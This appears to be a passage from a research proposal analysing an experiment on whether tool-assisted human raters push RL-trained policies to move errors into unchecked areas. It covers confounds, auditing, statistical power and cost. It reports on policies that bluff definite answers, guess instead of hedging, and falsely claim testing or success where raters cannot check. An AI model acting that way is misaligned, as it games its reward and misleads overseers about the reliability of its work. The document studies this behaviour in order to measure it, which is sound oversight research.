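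The other remedy is a reward model that calls tools itself. In *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) built one called Themis, which chose the better of two answers 93.3% of the time. An ordinary reward model based on the same language model did so 75.6% of the time. Themis did better on code (99.5% against 88.4%) but worse on questions that needed a Google search (64.9% against 72.4%).

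Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, trained a reward model to search for evidence. It reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for an existing reward model they trained further, without search, on the same 27,000 pairs. The examples favored search, because a language model had written the better answer in each pair with a reference document and the worse one without it. The two reward models also had different training histories.

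The gain was smaller when Hu and colleagues used reward models to choose training examples for policies. On that data, the searching model picked the better answer 75.2% of the time, against 68.9% for a reward model without tools. The 7-billion-parameter policies trained on their choices averaged 48.0% and 47.1%, respectively, on three tests of knowledge and truthfulness. The reward model with tools avoided using them when only correct judgments earned reward, and it searched too much when tool use earned reward even after a wrong judgment.

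Giving tools to only one arm's reward model could make errors appear to migrate. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* compared judges trained on the same data with and without code execution. Those with it did better on reasoning and instruction-following but slightly worse on chat and safety. A policy trained with such a judge might improve at code and get worse elsewhere, regardless of what the human raters could check.

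In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) combine an ordinary preference score with the results of separate checks, using fixed weights. Removing the fact checker cut accuracy on one benchmark from 73.1% to 54.0%. But the checker looks only at facts on which the two answers differ, so it misses errors that both contain. Letting it search the web instead of relying on the language model's memory lowered overall accuracy from 72.5% to 70.3%, possibly because the search results included irrelevant material.

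Many developers use reward models that receive only text, so the main experiment should too. The fairest design, though, would give every arm's reward model the same output from all three tools, so that only the ratings differed. A reward model fitted to code-execution ratings could then learn to penalize failing programs, while one fitted to no-tool ratings would get much less training signal to do so. This version would be worth adding if the test on single errors shows that the reward models missed much of what their raters knew.

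### Differences that arise in training

The policies may differ in how often they give a definite answer, even when every prompt asks for one program, one date and one source. Suppose the no-tool policy gives a definite year on 80 of 100 prompts, with 16 wrong, and hedges on the other 20. The code-execution policy gives a year on all 100 and gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on 20% of the years they state, but the code-execution policy makes four more factual errors per 100 prompts.

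Dividing errors by the number of years stated would hide the change that the bluffing example predicts, in which false answers replace hedged ones. The researchers should instead count errors per date requested, and auditors should record unrequested claims separately.

Accuracy and false answers can also rise together. In *KARL* (2026), rewarding only correctness improved accuracy but eliminated "I don't know" answers, and the models then made many false statements. This is another reason for the audit to count both correct and false answers.

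The arms may also differ in how strongly training optimizes the policy. Raters who can run code probably agree more often about which program is better, so their reward model may learn larger score gaps. With the same KL penalty, larger gaps move the policy further from its starting point. In the three-option example, doubling every reward without changing what raters can check raises factual bluffs from 43% to 47%, which could be mistaken for a small cross effect.

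I suggest recording how far each policy has drifted from the starting model and comparing policies at equal drift, in addition to the planned comparison at the last checkpoint. Rescaling the reward models so that their scores have the same spread wouldn't solve the problem, because if the gap between good and bad code has grown, rescaling shrinks the gap between accurate and false dates.

Stopping points matter because a model's behavior can reverse during training. *KnowRL* (2025) tracked how often a model refused to answer factual questions over 250 training steps. Refusals rose at first, even without a reward for refusing, because wrong answers were penalized. The model later learned to guess, which scored better than refusing. If one arm went through these stages faster than another, an audit after a fixed number of steps could find the faster arm guessing while the slower one was still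 cautious. AI judges could cheaply audit several earlier checkpoints to check for this, leaving the experts to audit the last one.

### What the auditors miss

If auditors miss the same share of factual errors in every arm, the measured cross effect will be too small but in the right direction. The bigger danger is that training makes errors harder to spot in some arms than in others. Suppose the no-tool policy makes 20 factual errors and auditors find 90% of them, or 18. The code-execution policy makes 26, but these are more convincing and auditors find only 70%, which is also about 18. The measured cross effect is then close to zero, although the true effect is +6.

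An audit can miss errors if it checks only whether each cited page supports the claim. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao, that had all passed an automatic correctness check. Of these, 33.2% cited several web pages that traced back to the same original source. An auditor who opened each page would find that it supported the claim, but the answer would appear to have independent confirmation that it lacked. If training in the search arm encouraged such citations, auditors would have to trace sources to their origin to notice.

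Auditors should also come from outside the raters' pool. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that checking a reward model against new ratings from the same people can't reveal a bias they share. A second team, working separately, can help estimate how many errors the first team missed. If one team finds 16 errors, the other finds 15 and 12 are on both lists, the standard estimate of the total is 16 × 15 / 12 = 20. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same errors.

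Auditors who guess which arm an answer came from may search harder for the errors they expect. If they know the migration hypothesis and notice unusually good code, they might check the date more carefully, which would exaggerate the cross effect. The researchers can avoid this by giving the program to one auditor and the date to another. They can also ask auditors to guess the arm at the end. With four arms, a success rate well above 25% would mean that the blinding had failed. *Using instrumental variables to disentangle treatment and placebo effects* describes how statisticians use similar data to measure how far participants in medical trials have worked out which treatment they received.

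Every arm answers the same prompts, so task difficulty is balanced between arms but not between error classes. Twenty factual errors per 100 answers might come from obscure dates that the policy never learned, while 20 code errors might come from simple slips. A change of six errors may therefore not mean the same thing in both classes, and the displacement ratio depends partly on how hard the researchers made each part of the prompts. They should set the mix of easy and hard items before training and report results for easy and hard items separately.

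| Confound | Bias in the measured cross effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with a tool produce fewer ratings | Either direction | Same pairs in every arm; equal daily hours |
| Tool leaves less time for facts | Upward | Log time per comparison; include a sham tool |
| Fatigue or another shared change in raters | Either direction | Plant errors throughout each shift; assign tools within each workplace |
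| Code counts for more in raters' choices | Upward | Test raters on pairs with the false facts marked |
| Raters ignore the tool | Toward zero | Analyze by assigned group; report actual use |
| Raters search or use chatbots on their own | Usually toward zero | Plant obscure false facts; record outside help |
| Raters quit one arm more than another | Either direction | Explain the possible assignments before the draw; track departures |
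| Reward model lacks the tool's evidence | Usually toward zero | Test it on single errors; add a version that receives tool output |
| Only one arm's reward model has tools | Probably upward | Same tool output in every arm |
| Policy hedges less often | Toward zero if counted per claim | Count errors per item requested |
| Policy makes more claims | Upward if counted per answer | Count unrequested claims separately |
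| Stronger optimization in one arm | Upward if training favors bluffs | Also compare policies at equal drift |
| Arms reach the same stage at different times | Either direction | Fix the last checkpoint; audit earlier ones too |
| Auditors miss convincing errors | Downward | Use two separate teams; trace sources to their origin |
| Auditors guess the arm | Upward if they expect migration | Split answers between auditors; test the blinding |
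| Error classes differ in difficulty | None between arms, but distorts the displacement ratio | Fix the mix of items; report easy and hard ones separately |

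## How many training runs are needed, and what they cost

Even without confounds, two policies trained the same way make different numbers of errors, so part of any difference between arms is due to chance. Researchers can measure this variation only by repeating the training several times in each arm. The number of repetitions largely determines how small an effect they can detect and how much they spend.

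### Why the training run is the unit

Training involves many random choices, such as the order of the prompts and the words the policy writes. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and changing it produces a different policy. Two control runs by Arunkumar and colleagues started from the same point but ended with true scores of 0.838 and 0.905.

Let t be the standard deviation of the error rate between runs of the same arm, and suppose it is 3 percentage points. Researchers train one policy in the no-tool arm and one in the code-execution arm, then audit 6,000 answers from each. If both policies get about 20% of dates wrong, treating the answers as independent gives the difference between the arms a standard error of 0.7 points. The actual standard error is 4.3 points because the error rate also varies between training runs. If the researchers used the 0.7-point figure, they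 would find a statistically significant difference about three times in four even if the tool had no effect.

Auditing more answers would only measure the same two policies more precisely. The claim that code execution leads to false dates is about the policies this kind of training tends to produce, and each run produces one example. An individual rating is the right unit for claims about raters, such as those about detection rates in the pilot.

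Some published comparisons leave out the variation between runs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with AI raters, pools the samples from three baseline runs and four debate runs before calculating its statistics, although its researchers checked that the debate runs varied about as much as the baseline runs. The intervals in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reflect only the choice of test problems. With the variation between two control runs included, the smallest detectable effect was about 3 points, and the paper makes no claim that depends on a smaller effect.

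### A worked power calculation

With r runs in each arm and m audited answers from each run, the variance of the difference between two arms is:

2 × (t² / r + p(1 − p) / (rm))

Here p is the error rate. The t² term comes from differences between runs, and the term containing p comes from auditing a limited number of answers. The sum is doubled because both arms vary.

Take p = 0.20, t = 0.03 and m = 1,000, with one date per answer. Then t² is 0.0009 and p(1 − p)/m is 0.00016, so differences between runs make up 85% of the total. The target is a cross effect of 6 points, the rise from 20 to 26 factual errors per 100 answers in the earlier migration example. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs per arm is:

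r = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0009 + 0.00016) / 0.06² ≈ 4.6

This assumes that the researchers know t, but they have to estimate it from a few runs. Allowing for that raises the requirement to six runs per arm, which gives 82% power, compared with 72% for five.

Doubling the audit to 2,000 answers per run lowers the standard error of the difference only from 1.88 to 1.81 points, while doubling the runs to twelve per arm lowers it to 1.33. Even with an unlimited audit, five runs per arm would fall just short of 80% power.

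Because expert audits are expensive, auditing fewer answers and training more policies can save money. Ten runs per arm with 150 audited answers each also give 82% power, and they need a quarter as much auditing and two thirds more training. But very small audits are risky if there are only a few runs. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training on a small budget, mentions a test whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. If a policy's error rate is 20%, an audit of 36 answers estimates it with a standard error of almost 7 percentage points.

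### Ratios, extra tests and results near zero

The displacement ratio is harder to estimate than the cross effect, because both of its parts are uncertain. With six runs per arm and an own effect of −12, each effect has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the two vary independently, a ratio of 0.5 has a standard error of:

√(1.9² + 0.5² × 1.9²) / 12 ≈ 0.18

The 95% interval then runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. With effects of −4 and +2, the ratio would still be 0.5, but its interval would run from below −0.6 to above 1.6. Halving the width of either interval would take about four times as many runs.

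Combining the cross effects of several error classes also increases the noise. Suppose code execution raises factual errors, citation errors and false claims of testing by 2 points each. The total is 6 points, but if the three classes vary independently, its standard error is 3.3 points, compared with 1.9 for a single class. Six runs per arm then give only 38% power, and 80% power requires 15 runs per arm.

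Testing more hypotheses also requires more runs. If each of the three tools has its own main test, the simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by three, and each arm needs eight runs instead of six. Correcting for all twelve comparisons between tool arms and the no-tool arm raises that to eleven. Because every tool is compared with the same no-tool arm, chance variation in the no-tool runs shifts all the results together. With 24 runs in total, giving nine to the no-tool arm and five to each of the others, instead of six to each arm, reduces the variance of each of these comparisons by about 7%.

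Showing that errors were removed takes more runs than showing that they migrated. With six runs per arm, the 95% interval for a cross effect extends about 4.2 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate of exactly zero would rule out a rise of 6 points but not one of 4. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either side takes eleven runs per arm.

### When runs share a reward model or raters

All these figures assume that the runs in an arm are independent. If the researchers fit one reward model per arm and train six policies against it, all six inherit the quirks of that model and of the raters behind it. Let u be the standard deviation in error rates that would come from fitting the reward model to a different group of raters. The variance becomes:

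2 × (u² + t² / r + p(1 − p) / (rm))

The u² term does not shrink as r grows. If u is 2 points, the standard error with six runs per arm rises from 1.9 to 3.4 points, and training more policies cannot bring it below 2.8.

Shared data can also make results look more stable than they are. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of agents trained by reinforcement learning, crossed three independent batches of training data with eight seeds. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variation. When the researchers drew their training sets from one batch instead of collecting new ones, the standard deviation on the hardest task fell from 0.36 to 0.18, and the catastrophic failures seen in three of ten runs disappeared from the results.

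The safest arrangement is to divide each arm's raters randomly into six teams, fit a reward model to each team's ratings, and train one policy against each reward model. If an arm has 10,000 comparisons, each reward model gets about 1,700, far fewer than the 16,000 used for *WebGPT*. The reward models will be noisier, but the noise will appear as differences between runs, which the analysis can account for.

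Using three larger teams with two policies each would give better reward models but leave only three independent units per arm. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in notes that AI agents write to themselves, runs with the same seed shared a topic and a planted falsehood. Treating those runs as independent gave a standard error of 0.056 when it should have been 0.105. With only three seeds, the corrected and uncorrected standard errors differed by up to a factor of 2.6, and the researchers considered even the corrected intervals untrustworthy.

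The same problem arises among the judgments of a single rater. If each rater supplies k labels, and two labels from one rater have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent labels by a factor called the *design effect*:

1 + (k − 1)ρ

The pilot's 400 judgments per detection rate gave a margin of error of about 5 points, assuming the judgments were independent. If 20 raters make 20 judgments each and the correlation between judgments by the same rater (ρ) is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95 and the margin grows to 6.5 points. If four raters make 100 each, it grows to 11 points. The researchers should therefore recruit many raters and take fewer labels from each.

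Auditing more answers from each policy helps little, as the formula also shows. In the power example, the correlation between two answers from the same policy is only 0.0056, but with 1,000 answers per policy the design effect is 6.6. Those 1,000 answers carry about as much information about the arm as one answer from each of 150 separately trained policies.

### How much training runs really vary

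Several recent studies repeated their reinforcement learning runs, and in most of them accuracy varied by less than the assumed 3 points. *QLPO* (2026), which compares methods for training reasoning models, reports standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 points for ordinary training of two models. In *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that locate items on a screen, three runs ended within 0.9 points of one another on every test. Runs for *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a project on training coding agents, varied by about 1.6 to 2 points, although they also differed in minor settings.

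Three runs give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the estimate is 0.5 points, the 95% interval for the true value is about 0.3 to 3.1 points. Averaging over several tests also hides how much the scores on each one vary between runs. One group of runs in *PRIOR* (2026), a study of tool use by models that read images, had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over all questions but 3.4 on the CharXiv test.

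These studies also measured what the training rewarded. A cross effect concerns errors that raters can't check, which training may leave much freer to vary. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve an arithmetic puzzle and to say so when it failed, then ran reinforcement learning 20 times from that starting point, rewarding only correct solutions.

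The share of puzzles solved had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The share of failures the model admitted had a standard deviation of 18.9 points and ranged from 26% to 90%. False claims of success, which resemble the false claims of testing in the gold audit, made up 9% to 28% of failed answers across 20 runs, which suggests a standard deviation of about 5 points. Across 19 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, they made up 2% to 59%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 15 points.

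Another of their experiments supports the explanation that behavior varies between runs when training doesn't specify it. The researchers taught the model to write "Thanks for the question" in some answers. When nothing in the prompt determined which answers, the phrase's frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined which answers, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly after reinforcement learning.

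The table shows how many runs per arm the experiment would need for different values of t, with the same 6-point target, 20% error rate and 1,000 audited answers per run.

| t | Runs per arm | Similar measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 | Spread between the coding-agent runs in *OpenThoughts-Agent* |
| 3 points | 6 | The value assumed above |
| 5 points | 13 | Puzzles solved, and false success claims in the small model, in Feng and colleagues |
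| 9 points | 37 | Admitted failures in Feng and colleagues, with a penalty for drift |
| 15 points | 100 | False success claims in the larger model in Feng and colleagues |

The larger values may be too pessimistic for this experiment. Feng and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main runs, whereas most recipes for training on human ratings include one. In their tests, adding a KL penalty on failed answers reduced the standard deviation for admitted failures from 18.9 to 8.9 points in the small model and from 28 to 9 in the larger one. But a stronger penalty also shrinks the effect the experiment is meant to detect, as it did in the three-option example. Small tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show such large variation, so t has to be measured for the experiment's own model and recipe.

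The researchers could train the no-tool policy six times before the other arms and estimate t from those runs, though the estimate would be rough. If it came out at 3 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.9 to 7.4, so the plan should include a rule for adding runs if the arms vary more than expected.

Using the same seeds in every arm might reduce the noise. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared two training methods this way. Each method's accuracy varied between seeds by 0.4 to 0.6 points, but the difference between the methods had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 to 0.3 points. That standard deviation would have been about 0.6 to 0.8 if the two methods' variations had been unrelated.

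However, pairing is unreliable. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and data order fixed and changed only how the computer divided up each batch, which alters rounding. The share of admitted failures then ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating a run with identical settings gave an identical result, so such a repeat would not count as another run. Every arm should also use the same hardware and software, because differences in either could look like effects of the tools.

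This sensitivity also affects the switch design, which starts from copies of a half-trained policy. Feng and colleagues restored the same half-trained model ten times and changed only the later random choices. In the most variable case, the share of failures a copy admitted ranged from 11% to 88%. One copy on each side of the switch would therefore show very little, so the researchers would need several copies of each of several policies.

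### What the full experiment would cost

Each training run on the full-length stories in the ICLR Blogposts re-examination needed roughly eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs for about three days, or about 576 GPU-hours. At that rate, four arms of six runs would take about 13,800 GPU-hours. The re-examination's team could do only one run at a time, and at that pace the 24 runs would take about 72 days.

The compute needed depends heavily on the model's size. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used NVIDIA's newer H100 GPUs to train models to write programs. A run with a 7-billion-parameter model took 32 GPUs for 19 hours, or about 600 GPU-hours. A run with a 32-billion-parameter model took 256 GPUs for 44 hours, or about 11,300 GPU-hours. At the larger size, 24 runs would need about 270,000 GPU-hours.

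The best guide to rating speed is the study by Jain and colleagues, whose raters averaged 14.2 ratings an hour on the harder sentences and from 13.0 to 25.2 in the other rounds. At 14 an hour, 40,000 comparisons, or 10,000 per arm, would take about 2,900 rater hours. The real figure could be higher, because those raters judged single sentences, and comparing two answers that each contain a program, a date and a source should take longer.

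Finding enough raters could also take time. Jain and colleagues wanted 256 hours per condition but got 185 in three days, because each group had only about 80 active raters. This experiment would need about 710 hours per arm, which would take roughly twelve days at the same pace. At the prices quoted earlier, the ratings would cost between $40,000 and more than $400,000.

The audit could take more human time than the ratings. In *SWE-Cycle*, a benchmark for coding agents (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), three full-time professionals checked whether an AI judge had scored the agents' work correctly. They each averaged one task an hour and worked at most eight hours a day. At that rate, the same three people would need 1,000 working days to audit 24,000 answers.

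Their tasks involved changes to real software projects, and they had to read issue descriptions, reference solutions and execution logs. Checking a ten-line function, one date and one source should be much faster. The table compares the two designs that give 82% power, using both their rate and an assumed ten minutes per answer.

| | 6 runs per arm, 1,000 audited answers each | 10 runs per arm, 150 audited answers each |
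|---|---|---|
| Training runs in four arms | 24 | 40 |
| GPU-hours, at 576 per run | 13,800 | 23,000 |
| Rater hours for 40,000 comparisons | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Audited answers | 24,000 | 6,000 |
| Expert hours, at one hour per answer | 24,000 | 6,000 |
| Expert hours, at ten minutes per answer | 4,000 | 1,000 |

The ten-run design saves at least 3,000 expert hours but uses about 9,200 extra GPU-hours, which is probably a good trade. However, if every run had its own team of raters, each reward model would get only 1,000 comparisons. These totals exclude the pilot, the audit of the starting policy and any sham-tool arm.

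Having a second team audit everything would double the expert hours. Guan and colleagues had a second researcher recheck only 48 of their 946 cases, without seeing the first verdicts, and found one mistake. A sample like that measures the auditors' error rate with far fewer hours, but it would have to include cases from every arm, since errors may be harder to spot in some arms than in others.

### What a smaller budget can buy

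The simplest way to cut costs is to run only two arms, no tool and code execution. Twelve runs need about 6,900 GPU-hours, and 20,000 comparisons take about 1,400 rater hours. This design still measures an own effect and a cross effect. It can't show whether search or citation lookup would have the same result, or whether errors moved because of what the code revealed or because running it took up the raters' time. The no-tool arm is necessary because two tool arms alone can't distinguish migration from removal.

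AI raters cut the price of 40,000 comparisons to less than $400. They would let the researchers find faults in the audit and get a first estimate of t. The results wouldn't carry over directly to human raters, and the estimate of t would leave out differences between teams of people.

Small models cost even less to train. Arunkumar and colleagues completed their original 15 training runs, with a 4-billion-parameter model, in about 30 hours on one laptop. At that speed, four arms of six runs each would take two days. But a small model may be too weak to exploit the gaps in its raters' checks, as Phi-3.5-mini was at first.

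The prompts also have to suit the model's ability. Zheng and colleagues trained separate policies with tests that covered more or fewer large inputs. Tests with more large inputs led to fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers, while the share of problems solved hardly changed. This trade-off appeared on problems of medium difficulty with the 7-billion-parameter model, but only on hard problems with the 32-billion-parameter model. An experiment could miss a real effect if it gave a small model prompts designed for a large one, or a large model prompts designed for a small one.

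The researchers could also do fewer runs and detect only large effects. With three runs per arm and t at 3 points, the smallest cross effect they could detect with 80% power is about 10 points, a rise from 20% of dates wrong to 30%. Three runs would be enough to detect an effect like the 28-point rise in the three-option example, but would probably miss the 6-point rise.
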